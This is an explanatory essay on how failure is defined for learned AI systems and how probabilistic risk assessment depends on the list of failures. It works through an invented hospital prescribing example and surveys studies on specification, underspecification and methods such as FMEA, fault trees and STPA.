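# Defining failure in probabilistic AI systems, and how risk assessments depend on the definition

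## What a failure list is and how a risk assessment uses it

A risk assessment is an organised estimate of what harm a system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. The quantitative form, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), developed in the nuclear and space industries. It starts from a list of the ways the system can fail. An analyst gives each entry a likelihood and a consequence, combines them, and compares the result with a limit. A failure missing from the list never receives a likelihood, so the later steps cannot make up for the gap.

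Engineers can list a pump's possible failures using its drawings, decades of maintenance records and a specification that states what the pump must do, completely enough to check against. Much of this is missing for a system that learned its behaviour from data. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, complained that machine learning "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures", unlike the disciplines used to build bridges and nuclear plants. Those older disciplines also supply most of the vocabulary for describing failure, including terms that look interchangeable but have different meanings.

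### From a fault to a harmed patient

A hospital might use a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, to read patient notes and draft antibiotic prescriptions. A doctor approves, corrects or rejects each draft. The usual terms for what can go wrong come from dependable computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. The total state includes the system's computation, stored information and physical condition. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

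Suppose the model learned from records that included few children, so it gives too little weight to a patient's age. That is the fault, and it lies dormant as long as the patients are adults. A child's notes activate it and make an intermediate value in the computation wrong, which is the error. The failure occurs when an adult dose appears in the draft.

The model can fail without the hospital failing. Avižienis and colleagues treat a system as a set of components that are themselves systems, and they say a component's failure becomes a fault in the system that contains it. The prescribing service consists of the model and the doctor, so a bad draft is a fault in that service. If the doctor corrects the dose, the service has not failed. An assessor who counts bad drafts and one who counts bad approved prescriptions will correctly report different failure rates for the same week's work.

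The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter more for a model than for a valve, because an engineer can take a valve apart and find the crack. The claim that having too few children in the training records caused the adult dose may never be confirmed, and the definition allows a cause to remain a hypothesis.

A failure mode is a distinct way of failing. Avižienis and colleagues separate failures of content from failures of timing, and failures that set off a warning from those that do not. An adult dose for a child is a failure of content, while a draft that arrives after the doctor has gone home is a failure of timing. A failure taxonomy sorts the modes into classes by a stated rule, such as cause or symptom. Even a careful taxonomy may be incomplete. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, which would give 256 combinations if all were possible. They identified 31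 likely combinations and added that more might turn up.

Hazard, harm and risk concern what happens outside the machine. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions around it. An approved adult dose waiting at the pharmacy for a child is a hazard, although nobody has been harmed yet and a pharmacist or parent may still notice. Harm is the injury. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so it depends on what stands between the hazard and the patient. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of crossing the ocean in a rowboat or in the *Queen Elizabeth*, where the hazard is the same but the risk is very different. In the hospital, the doctor is the safeguard that lowers the risk, as the larger ship does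 at sea.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick were writing in the middle of a public quarrel over nuclear power, and they wanted a definition that both sides could calculate with. To ask about risk, they proposed, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer takes the form of a table in which each row is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. The risk is the whole table:

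R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

The account has lasted. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still characterises risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios, and cites the 1981 paper for it. An older definition makes risk a single number, the expected value of the harm, and the textbook chapter *Definitions and Terminology* traces it to a paper that Abraham de Moivre published in 1711. To get that number, the analyst multiplies along each row and adds up the column:

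expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. Multiplying probability by damage can give a rare catastrophe the same value as a frequent nuisance, and they regarded these as "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. But the curve's height at each level is also a sum, which the analyst finds by adding the probabilities of all the scenarios in the table that are at least that bad. In either case, leaving a scenario out of the table has the same effect on the result as giving it a probability of zero.

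Invented figures for the hospital show how much can depend on this. The assessors list one failure mode, a wrong dose. The model drafts a wrong dose once in 1,000 prescriptions, and the doctor misses one in 20 of those. For simplicity, every wrong dose that gets past the doctor counts as one harmful error. The rate is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000, or 5 harmful errors per 100,000 prescriptions. The hospital's limit is 10 per 100,000, so the system passes.

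The model can also fail in a way nobody listed, by leaving out a dose. Some antibiotic courses start with a larger first dose, which the model in this example omits in 1 of every 500 drafts. The omission is harder to notice because every dose on the page is correct, and the doctor misses it 1 time in 4. The error therefore gets past the doctor in 1/500 × 1/4 = 1/2,000 drafts, or 50 per 100,000.

| Scenario | Drafted | Missed by the doctor | Harmful errors per 100,000 |
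|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| Dose left out | 1 in 500 | 1 in 4 | 50 |
| Total | | | 55 |

With one more row in the table, the total is 55 and the system fails by a wide margin, even though the model, the doctor and the patients are the same as before.

The assessors could easily have left out the row. If they had defined a wrong dose as any stated dose outside the permitted range, a draft that omitted the first dose and gave the rest correctly would pass. They could run the same check on a million drafts and measure the rate of wrong doses very precisely, and the total would still be about 5. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this case by defining failure against what the system is for, rather than its written description, so a service can comply with its specification and still fail. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from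 its consequences, and that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable".

The table also depends on the method analysts use to fill it in, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees or system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) observed in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* that different methods can produce different sets of scenarios for the same problem. Each scenario is also a category, and somebody has to decide what it includes. "Wrong dose", for example, covers both a tenfold overdose and a slight underdose.

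Kaplan and Garrick concluded from this that risk is relative to the observer. In their example, some people had put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach in for his mail, he would have said of course not, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

### What "probabilistic" means, and three ways of not knowing

A probabilistic AI system is one whose behaviour comes from data, so its developers usually state its correctness as a rate rather than guarantee it in each case. Most language models are also probabilistic in a narrower sense, because they choose each word by a weighted random draw. The same notes can therefore yield a right dose on one run and a wrong one on the next. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) classes this variability across sampling runs under "prediction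 uncertainty". Without the random draw, the hospital's system would always produce the same draft from the same notes, but it would still be probabilistic in the broad sense because some fraction of its drafts would still be wrong.

Random variation of this kind remains even when the analyst knows the error rate exactly. If the model drafts a wrong dose in one of every 1,000 prescriptions on average, a batch of 1,000 will contain no wrong doses about 37 per cent of the time, and occasionally it will contain three or four. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its 2017 guidance on uncertainty in PRA, describes it as uncertainty that more knowledge of the system cannot reduce. PRA models represent this part of the uncertainty directly.

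In practice nobody knows the rate exactly. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability. A frequency is a measurable fact about repeated trials, such as how many drafts in 1,000 contain a wrong dose, while a probability expresses someone's state of knowledge, including knowledge about a frequency. In the fuller version of their definition, each row of the table therefore contains a curve of probabilities over possible frequencies. If the hospital checked 10,000 drafts and found 10 wrong doses, the best estimate would be 1 in 1,000, but a conventional 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. With the doctor's miss rate held at 1 in 20, that gives between 2.4 and 9.2 harmful errors per 100,000 drafts.

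That whole interval lies below the limit of 10, but the true figure in the example is 55. An assessor who reported the interval would have been open about the limits of the sample. However, the interval covers only uncertainty about the rate of a listed failure, and the error comes from a failure missing from the list. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) describes the same problem in spacecraft risk assessment. It says that analysts routinely give decision-makers a range that reflects only uncertainty about the listed events, which creates the false impression that the analysts have dealt with uncertainty.

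The NRC uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about what the model leaves out. Both this and doubt about the rates are types of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The guidance also names model uncertainty, which arises when analysts have no agreed way to represent some part of the system. The figure of 1 in 20 for the doctor is an example because it is based on constant vigilance, but a doctor who has approved 500 good drafts in a row may read the next one less closely.

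The literature on language models also uses the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic", but usually to describe uncertainty about a single answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads, where no further training data would improve on 50 per cent. A model's confidence in every dose it drafted could be well judged even if the hospital assessors' failure list had no row for omitted doses. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) finds the two-way division too crude for language models even when it is applied to single answers.

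### Can an analyst allow for what is missing?

Some omissions are deliberate. The hospital's assessors might leave out prescriptions written at night because they have no data on the night shift. For gaps like this, the NRC recommends a bounding analysis, in which assessors make a pessimistic assumption about the missing part and check whether their conclusion still holds. The guidance acknowledges that assessors can't do this for gaps they don't know about, and leaves those to other protections, such as safety margins.

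Kaplan and Garrick were more hopeful in their response to a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear plants from 1975. The critic argued that any list of scenarios is finite while the real list is infinite, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a row labelled "other" and estimating its frequency as for any other row. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence for this estimate, because any "other" scenario that had already happened would have its own row. They can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to estimate the frequency from the number of years without such an event.

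At a rate of 50 harmful omissions per 100,000 prescriptions, the hospital's first 10,000 prescriptions should have produced about five, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1 per cent. A clean record would therefore be strong evidence against a failure that common, but only if somebody would have noticed the omissions. A patient who misses a first dose may recover more slowly, and staff may put that down to the infection. Failures that no one has defined are the hardest to recognise, so a clean record is weakest as evidence against them.

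Kaplan and Garrick also replied to the critic that any alternative to building reactors needs its own risk analysis, which will be incomplete too, so incompleteness "cannot be used to argue for one branch of the decision tree over another". They seem to overlook that some lists are more incomplete than others, and that a long record of use leaves fewer failures unknown. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2016) looked at 19 families of space launcher. On average, about 28 per cent of the first few launches failed to reach orbit, against about 7 per cent over the long run. A hospital that compares a new drafting model with doctors who write their own prescriptions is comparing a short record with a very long one.

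Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the size of the gap for the Space Shuttle. They took a late risk model, which included the lessons of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, and removed those lessons to approximate what a detailed assessment would have shown before the accidents. Just before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* was lost, they put the real risk at about five times that earlier figure. The difference includes underestimated risks as well as omitted ones. Engineers already knew that cold could make the booster seals fail and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they had underestimated both risks. Giving a failure a probability far too close to zero does much the same damage as leaving it off the list. Benjamin and colleagues therefore want a margin between the calculated risk and the limit, like the margins engineers routinely keep for mass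 and cost. They argue that omitting this margin assumes that the unknown and underestimated risks are small compared with the known ones.

Everett and Dezfuli size such an allowance with a completeness factor, the probability of failure from known causes divided by the probability from all causes. In the hospital it is 5/55, or about 9 per cent. The denominator has to come from outside the list. For rockets it can come from launch records, which show that failure rates have historically not fallen below about 1 in 200, so a calculated rate much lower than 1 in 500 for a new design deserves suspicion. The hospital would have to find a comparable record for software that drafts prescriptions, and its estimate of the missing risk would depend heavily on which earlier systems it judged similar.

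## Conceptual arguments: why a learned system is hard to specify

The hospital's assessors overlooked the missing first doses because their definition of a wrong dose was too narrow. A full specification would have prevented this, but it would have to give the right prescription for every possible set of notes, and a hospital that could write one would hardly need a model that learns from examples. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, observed that people often use machine learning on problems that are hard to specify, and that they might not have needed it for easier ones.

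Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input in all but the most trivial applications. If a car is required to "detect a pedestrian in the road", for example, engineers still have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away or how well hidden one can be, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. Reviewers can read the instructions that produce ordinary software's behaviour, but Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a learned component's behaviour comes essentially from data. Their working group, which included members from Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF, listed "specifiability" among seven main challenges in certifying such components.

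### Who decides what correct service is

If nobody can write down what correct service is, defining failure as a departure from it doesn't settle what counts as a failure. In practice, people use several definitions, which sometimes conflict. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) considers three accounts of what it means for a product to work and finds problems with each. The first is that a product works if it is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. The second is that it works if it lives up to the vendor's claims, but meeting the claims the vendor chose may not solve the customer's problem. The third is that it works if it meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it, which is broad enough to include ethical objections of every kind.

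An assessor faces much the same choice between the written specification, the designers' intent and what the affected people can accept. All three conflict in one of Raji and colleagues' cases. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group, used Amazon's face recognition product, Rekognition, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. At its default setting, the software falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of them people of colour.

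Rekognition had not failed by the standard of its settings, because it reported the pairs that reached the default level of confidence. Amazon replied that police should set the level at 95 or 99 per cent, which would make the setting the mistake. Raji and colleagues answer that Amazon had itself promoted the product with levels of 80 or 85 per cent, and that the advice to raise them was hard to find in the manuals. To someone whom the police might arrest, a false match is a failure at any setting. The test therefore contains no failures by the written settings, one by Amazon's stated intent (the choice of threshold) and 28 by the standard of the people it matched. Each count is clear enough once the assessor has chosen a standard, but nothing in the software determines which standard to choose.

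### What a rate leaves open

Developers often get around the lack of a specification by requiring a success rate, which defines failure for a batch of outputs but not for any single output. Suppose the hospital requires 99 per cent of drafts to be correct. A batch of 1,000 can contain ten wrong drafts and pass, but an eleventh makes it fail, even though that draft may be no worse for its patient than the first.

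Burton's notation makes the difference exact. Let A(i) mean that an input *i* satisfies the assumptions about how people will use the system, and let G(i) mean that the system's output for that input meets the safety guarantees. The strict requirement covers every case:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i)

A single bad output breaks it. Since nobody can prove this for every input to a realistic system, Burton substitutes a condition on the probability, with AC as the lowest acceptable value:

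P(G(i) | A(i)) ≥ AC

This second condition tolerates a share of bad outputs up to 1 − AC. Whether a system meets it also depends on how often each kind of input occurs, which engineers can never know perfectly for something like a self-driving car. For example, a detector that misses pedestrians in snow will have a higher failure rate in Oslo than in Madrid.

The rate also leaves out how the errors are distributed. Suppose a car's camera takes ten pictures a second and its software finds a pedestrian in 99 per cent of them, missing ten in 1,000. If the misses are scattered, each lasts a tenth of a second, and software that tracks objects between pictures can fill the gap. If all ten are consecutive, the software misses the pedestrian for a full second, during which a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres. Independent misses would almost never occur in a row like this,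 but the cause of the first miss, such as a dark coat, is usually still there in the next picture. Burton therefore allows for extra requirements, including a maximum number of successive errors and an even spread of errors across types of input.

Burton's causal model of machine-learning safety gives engineers a way to decide when a single error matters. It adapts Avižienis and colleagues' chain from fault to failure. Burton uses "insufficiency" for a weakness in the learned model, such as the hospital model's neglect of age, and "triggering conditions" for the inputs that expose it. A wrong output becomes a safety-related failure only if later steps, such as a plausibility check, don't compensate for it enough and it can lead to an unsafe action. On this account, the 99 per cent figure matters less than which errors in the remaining 1 per cent get past those later steps, and the engineers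 must still specify which actions are unsafe.

Without that step, an error rate that seems acceptable can hide a great deal of harm. Raji and colleagues describe how the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to take an English exam required for a British visa. ETS classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts later estimated the method's error rate at anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent. If those figures describe the share of invalid results that were wrong, there were between about 340 and 10,200 false accusations. Even at the lowest estimate, hundreds of people may have lost a visa for something they did not do.

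### When accurate outputs are dangerous

Some hazards involve no wrong output. Smith, Denney and Pai classified the ways a learned component can contribute to a hazard, and called them hazard contribution modes. Gupta explains in his summary that these are broader than failure modes because they include cases in which the component has not failed. The scheme distinguishes accurate outputs from erroneous ones, and performance that engineers saw in training and validation from performance they did not.

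One example is a car that steers by lane markings. If road workers have removed some of them, the car may follow other markings and keep exactly the right distance from them, but in the wrong lane. Another example is two aircraft flying head-on towards each other in uncontrolled airspace, where convention has both pilots bank right. An automated system might accurately learn from its data on many encounters that banking left avoids a collision, but when it meets a human pilot who follows the convention, both aircraft turn to the same side. The scheme assumes that engineers can define safe limits for the whole system, which is often easier than defining a correct output for the component. For example, a requirement that the aircraft stay apart allows either a left or a right turn.

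Air traffic control also offers some of the most detailed measurements of how a system's accuracy can fail to reflect the consequences of its errors. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on written transcripts of 500 instructions from American and European controllers. Each model had to identify the action, such as a climb or a turn, and the details, such as the aircraft's callsign, the altitude, the runway and any condition on when to act. Five controllers had marked the correct answers. The conventional score, F1, combines the share of the marked details that a model found with the share of its answers that were right, and counts every kind of detail equally.

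For a second score, the researchers asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate the severity of missing each kind of detail from 0 to 10. Altitude and runway each averaged 8.8, and speed 2.6. These ratings became weights in a geometric mean:

score = exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

Here *w* is the weight of a detail, and *m* is 1 if the model found it and 0 if it did not. The constant ε, set at 0.00001, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A single important omission lowers this score much more than it lowers an ordinary weighted average, in which the details a model gets right make up for one it misses. One instruction in the study is for an aircraft to turn to a heading of 240 degrees and contact the tower on a given frequency. A model that misses only the heading gets 0.67 by the weighted average and 0.02 by the geometric formula. A model that misses only the frequency gets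 0.83 and about 0.15.

GPT-5.4 did best, with an F1 of 0.737 and a consequence score of 0.541. Individual outputs show more clearly how the two scores differ. One output from Qwen-plus left out the label for the tower and scored 0.909 on F1 and 0.824 by consequence. One from Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the callsign from an instruction to climb, so it didn't identify which aircraft should climb. It still scored 0.889 on F1, but only 0.01 by consequence.

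Voss (2026) covered the study's presentation at the language-processing conference EMNLP that October in a news report, *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*. Voss wrote that models could score a perfect 1.0 on meaning and still get a runway or altitude wrong. That can't happen with the study's F1 measure, which counts only exact matches, so a wrong runway always lowers the score, though the drop may be small.

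The gap between GPT-5.4's F1 and its consequence score is also a poor measure of hidden danger. When Chang and colleagues required only the core details of each instruction, the consequence score rose to 0.737, the same as the F1. Some apparent omissions were labelling errors. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of the 93 instructions that gave a numerical heading, but models often put it under a neighbouring label. The constant in the researchers' formula also matters more than they suggest. Setting it to 0.001 would raise the score for the missed heading from 0.02 to 0.10, although they report that varying it left the scores unchanged.

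The controllers' judgements are better evidence. They rated whether each of 200 outputs preserved the operational meaning of the instruction, and their ratings correlated more strongly with the consequence score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

In a second task, models judged 1,000 constructed versions of a pilot's readback, in which the pilot repeats an instruction to confirm it. GPT-4o-mini rated the risk too low in 46 per cent of cases and Qwen-plus in 5 per cent, although their consequence scores on the first task were almost equal. This suggests that picking out the details of an instruction and recognising a dangerous error are separate abilities. The set contained equal numbers of each type of readback, so these rates do not describe real radio traffic.

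Even among controllers, the seriousness of an omission depends on the setting. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of ground traffic at Singapore's Changi Airport, took its weights from five tower controllers in Beijing. It gave conditions a weight of 0.95, close to the 1.0 for a callsign. The larger study, which also covered aircraft in the air, gave them 0.5. The panels and questionnaires differed, but the setting also helps explain the gap, because on the ground a limit on where an aircraft may go is often the most important part of the message.

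Whether personal advice is safe may depend on facts that are not in the text. In *Safe for Whom?*, published in July 2026, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had evaluators rate the safety of answers about health and finance from three leading models. Evaluators who did not know the user's circumstances rated answers to highly vulnerable users 5 out of 7 ("safe"), while those who knew the circumstances rated the same answers 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Prompts that included the background users said they would disclose did not close the gap. A hospital could have the same problem if a patient's kidney disease were recorded in another department's files, because the draft would look correct to anyone who saw only the notes.

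### Models that pass the same test

Developers who have no specification usually have a test set, examples they hold back from training, and may treat a good score on it as the definition of correct behaviour. Models with nearly the same score can still perform differently on other inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers on the same data by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

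D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. If those models behave differently elsewhere, the developer can't use that test to choose between them, and the flaw the developer gets depends partly on luck. Training can also reward a flaw. The researchers mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the classifier's data, so one would expect retraining to produce the same flaw.

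The effect also appeared in medical models intended for real use. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage. Their accuracy varied more from model to model on images from a camera type absent from the training data, and two of them had clearly different patterns of over- and underconfidence on those images. But the size of the effect depends on the new conditions. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the spread among the 50 image classifiers was only about twice its usual size.

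Later researchers have tried to narrow the choice by adding requirements. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, added a requirement based on clinicians' expectations. The researchers looked for places where, as a measurement rose, a model's predicted risk moved in the opposite direction from what clinicians expected. This kind of check can reject a model that performs well on the test set, but it covers only the expectations clinicians have stated.

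Language models brought a related problem, in which the gap is in the user's request. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. For between 50 and 73 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and task set, ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically. Models also often missed the intended reading even after 25 attempts. D'Amour and colleagues could detect a gap in the specification because their models disagreed, but an assessor who ran one of these programming requests ten times would often get consistent answers and could easily mistake an ambiguous request for a clear one.

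### Products that never worked

The arguments so far concern systems that do their job most of the time, but Raji and colleagues also studied products that could not do it at all. From a repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had reportedly failed and caused harm. They grouped the causes into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication, such as false advertising.

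Some tasks are impossible in principle. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on software that they said could predict criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between faces and criminality is bias in who gets labelled a criminal. Such software could run without a fault and match its test labels 99 per cent of the time, so an analyst listing its malfunctions would find none.

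Other tasks are impossible for lack of data. Software that predicts where crimes will happen needs accurate records of where they have happened, and Raji and colleagues argue that such records will never exist. Victims report some crimes more than others, and police find more crime in the places they patrol. A model trained on these records may predict future police records quite well and so appear to work.

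A risk assessment usually starts by assuming that the product is useful, so it can miss the possibility that the product doesn't work. If the product can't do its job, there is no benefit to weigh against the harms, and the list of risks omits that failure even though its probability is close to 1.

Raji and colleagues concede that claims of impossibility can rest on contested philosophical or moral grounds, which makes them hard to use in practice, and that a task may be impossible for one developer but feasible for another with better data. Their cases came from reports of harm, so they can't be used to estimate what share of products never worked, and they predate the current generation of language models. Better models have probably made some of the tasks they classed as impossible feasible, but no model can predict criminality from faces if faces contain no information about it.

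### Working with a partial specification

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty because they seldom need the whole specification. Burton proposes stating safety requirements as constraints on a model's behaviour. The hospital could forbid any draft that contains a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, or a dose above the maximum for a child's weight. Software can check both rules without a definition of the best prescription, and the second rule would have caught the adult dose for a child. Engineers can also limit the conditions in which a system operates, so that they have fewer cases to specify.

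These rules would still not have caught the missing first dose. Burton says that a safety case needs an argument that its requirements have no significant gaps, but he does not develop that argument, which is the hard part. A constraint can remove a hazard very effectively, but only once somebody has thought of that hazard, so a partial specification has the same weakness as the list of failures.

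People can also often recognise an unacceptable outcome without being able to define a correct one. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could switch off with a wave of the hand, after tests showed that they could also switch it off by accident. Raji and colleagues point out that no sensor can recognise a wave with complete accuracy. But the engineers did not need a perfect definition of a wave to know that an alarm must not switch off by accident, and they could have added a failsafe. Raji and colleagues likewise found no precise definition of a working product, so they listed the ways products fail.

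The air traffic controllers' answers suggest the limits of this approach. When Chang and colleagues asked the 40 controllers about a readback with a critical value wrong or missing, 92.5 per cent placed it in one of the two most serious categories. For a readback that dropped a condition, 45 per cent did so and 50 per cent chose the category just below those two. The controllers agreed strongly about the error that is dangerous in almost every situation, but much less about the one whose danger depends on the situation.

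In medical research, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) takes a broader approach by flagging risky kinds of statements in answers to patients, including dosages and treatment instructions, without judging whether they are correct. This avoids defining a correct answer, but harmless advice can get the same flag as dangerous advice.

A more sceptical reply is that these problems are not specific to machine learning. Avižienis and colleagues accepted that a service from any computer system could meet its specification and still fail, and no hospital has a complete specification for its doctors. It follows that learned systems are not unsafe simply because nobody can fully specify them. The reply is less convincing as a reason to treat them like other workers, because people have ways of dealing with gaps in their instructions. According to research cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025),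 underspecification is common in human language, but people in conversation were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions.

A junior doctor who is unsure whether a course of antibiotics starts with a larger dose can ask a colleague, who then learns that the guidance is unclear. If a model follows one reading of the guidance and drafts the same course every time, the doctor who reviews it gets no such warning. Newer models may ask for clarification more often, and developers can train them to, but the hospital would still need to check that its model asks at the right moments.

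## Analysis methods compared: what each one counts as a failure

The hospital's assessors tried to think of ways a prescription could go wrong and came up with only one. Safety engineers have more methodical ways to list what can go wrong. They may go through the system's parts, work back from one unwanted event, examine the instructions that people and machines give each other, or study the conditions in which the system operates. The method largely determines what an analyst counts as a failure, and therefore whether the table includes the missing first dose.

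### Going through the parts

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the military engineering of the 1940s. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The analyst lists the functions of a component, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could go wrong. For each failure mode, the analyst records the effect, the cause and any control that might reveal it, then scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. A detection score of 10 means the controls are least likely to catch the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the failures with the highest numbers get attention first.

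The hospital's process has four main steps: the software collects the patient's notes, the model drafts a prescription, the doctor reviews it, and the pharmacy receives the approved version. Rismani and colleagues sorted the failures in their own analysis by whether a function was lost, did too little, did too much or did something unintended. An analyst could use the same headings as prompts for the drafting step. If the step's function is to "state every dose in the course", the prompts suggest a blank draft, one that omits a dose, one with an extra dose and one that names the wrong drug, so the analyst would find the missing first dose under "too little".

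But the result depends on how the analyst words the function. With "state a dose within the permitted range", the same prompts lead to doses that are too high or too low, and the omission doesn't come up. An analyst who did list both failures might score them like this, again with invented figures:

| Failure mode | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
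| Wrong dose | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| First dose missing | 7 | 6 | 6 | 252 |

The omission ranks first mainly because it is harder to notice. The numbers give only a crude ranking of the failures. 252 is about twice 120, but omissions caused ten times as many harmful errors in the earlier example.

FMEA is weaker at finding problems that no single step causes. Suppose the emergency department gives a patient the larger first dose and records it on a paper chart. The model reads the electronic notes and drafts the full course, including the first dose. The doctor approves the draft, which matches the notes, and the patient gets the first dose twice. Each step performs its listed function, so an analyst who examined the steps one at a time could easily miss the overdose.

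Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues more broadly that FMEA and similar hardware techniques do not suit AI. These techniques assume that parts break at random, at rates engineers have measured. Software fails systematically, meaning that each failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design or its documentation can remove. Learned models add another difficulty because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

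This is a good reason not to apply one hospital's failure rate to another, since a systematic fault will show up more often where more patients trigger it. It is a weaker reason to stop asking FMEA's questions, because an analyst can ask how a step might go wrong without assuming that it fails at random, and can still measure how often a systematic fault shows up among one hospital's patients.

### Working back from one event

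In a fault tree, the analyst starts with a single unwanted event, called the top event, and works back to its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur. A tree for the missing dose could look like this:

- **Patient starts the course without the larger first dose (AND)**
  - The draft on the screen lacks the dose (OR)
    - The model leaves it out: 180 per 100,000 drafts
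    - The display cuts off the first line: 20 per 100,000 drafts
  - The doctor does not notice: 1 time in 4

If the causes are independent, the analyst combines them as follows:

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is close to p₁ + p₂ when both are small

AND: P = p₁ × p₂

The draft therefore lacks the dose about 200 times in 100,000. The doctor misses a quarter of those omissions, which gives the same 50 per 100,000 as before. The tree also shows that repairing the display would remove only a tenth of the problem.

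The hospital might add a pharmacist who misses one omission in ten. Adding the pharmacist's misses as a third branch under the AND gate lowers the calculated rate from 50 to 5 per 100,000, assuming they are independent of the doctor's. But if both look at the same screen and check only that each dose is within range, the pharmacist will overlook nearly everything the doctor overlooked, and the actual rate will stay close to 50. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the tree includes it only if the analyst thinks to add a branch for it.

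The top event limits a fault tree much as the wording of a function limits an FMEA. Assessors worried about overdoses would put "patient receives a dose above the permitted range" at the top, and the tree would omit missed doses because they don't cause that event. To include them, the assessors would need a broader event, such as "patient receives the wrong treatment", and a much larger tree.

### Examining the instructions

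System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who proposed a new model of accidents in the early 2000s, and her colleague John Thomas. They treat safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens because the people and machines in charge of a process did not keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything broke. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the method's four steps and applies them to three AI systems, one of them similar to the prescription example.

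The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes people want to avoid, and then identifies the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, the main loss is a patient's death or injury. One hazard is too little antibiotic in the blood of a patient with a serious infection, and another is too much antibiotic in a patient's blood. These hazards are states of the patient, not the software, so the analyst can list them without first defining a wrong dose.

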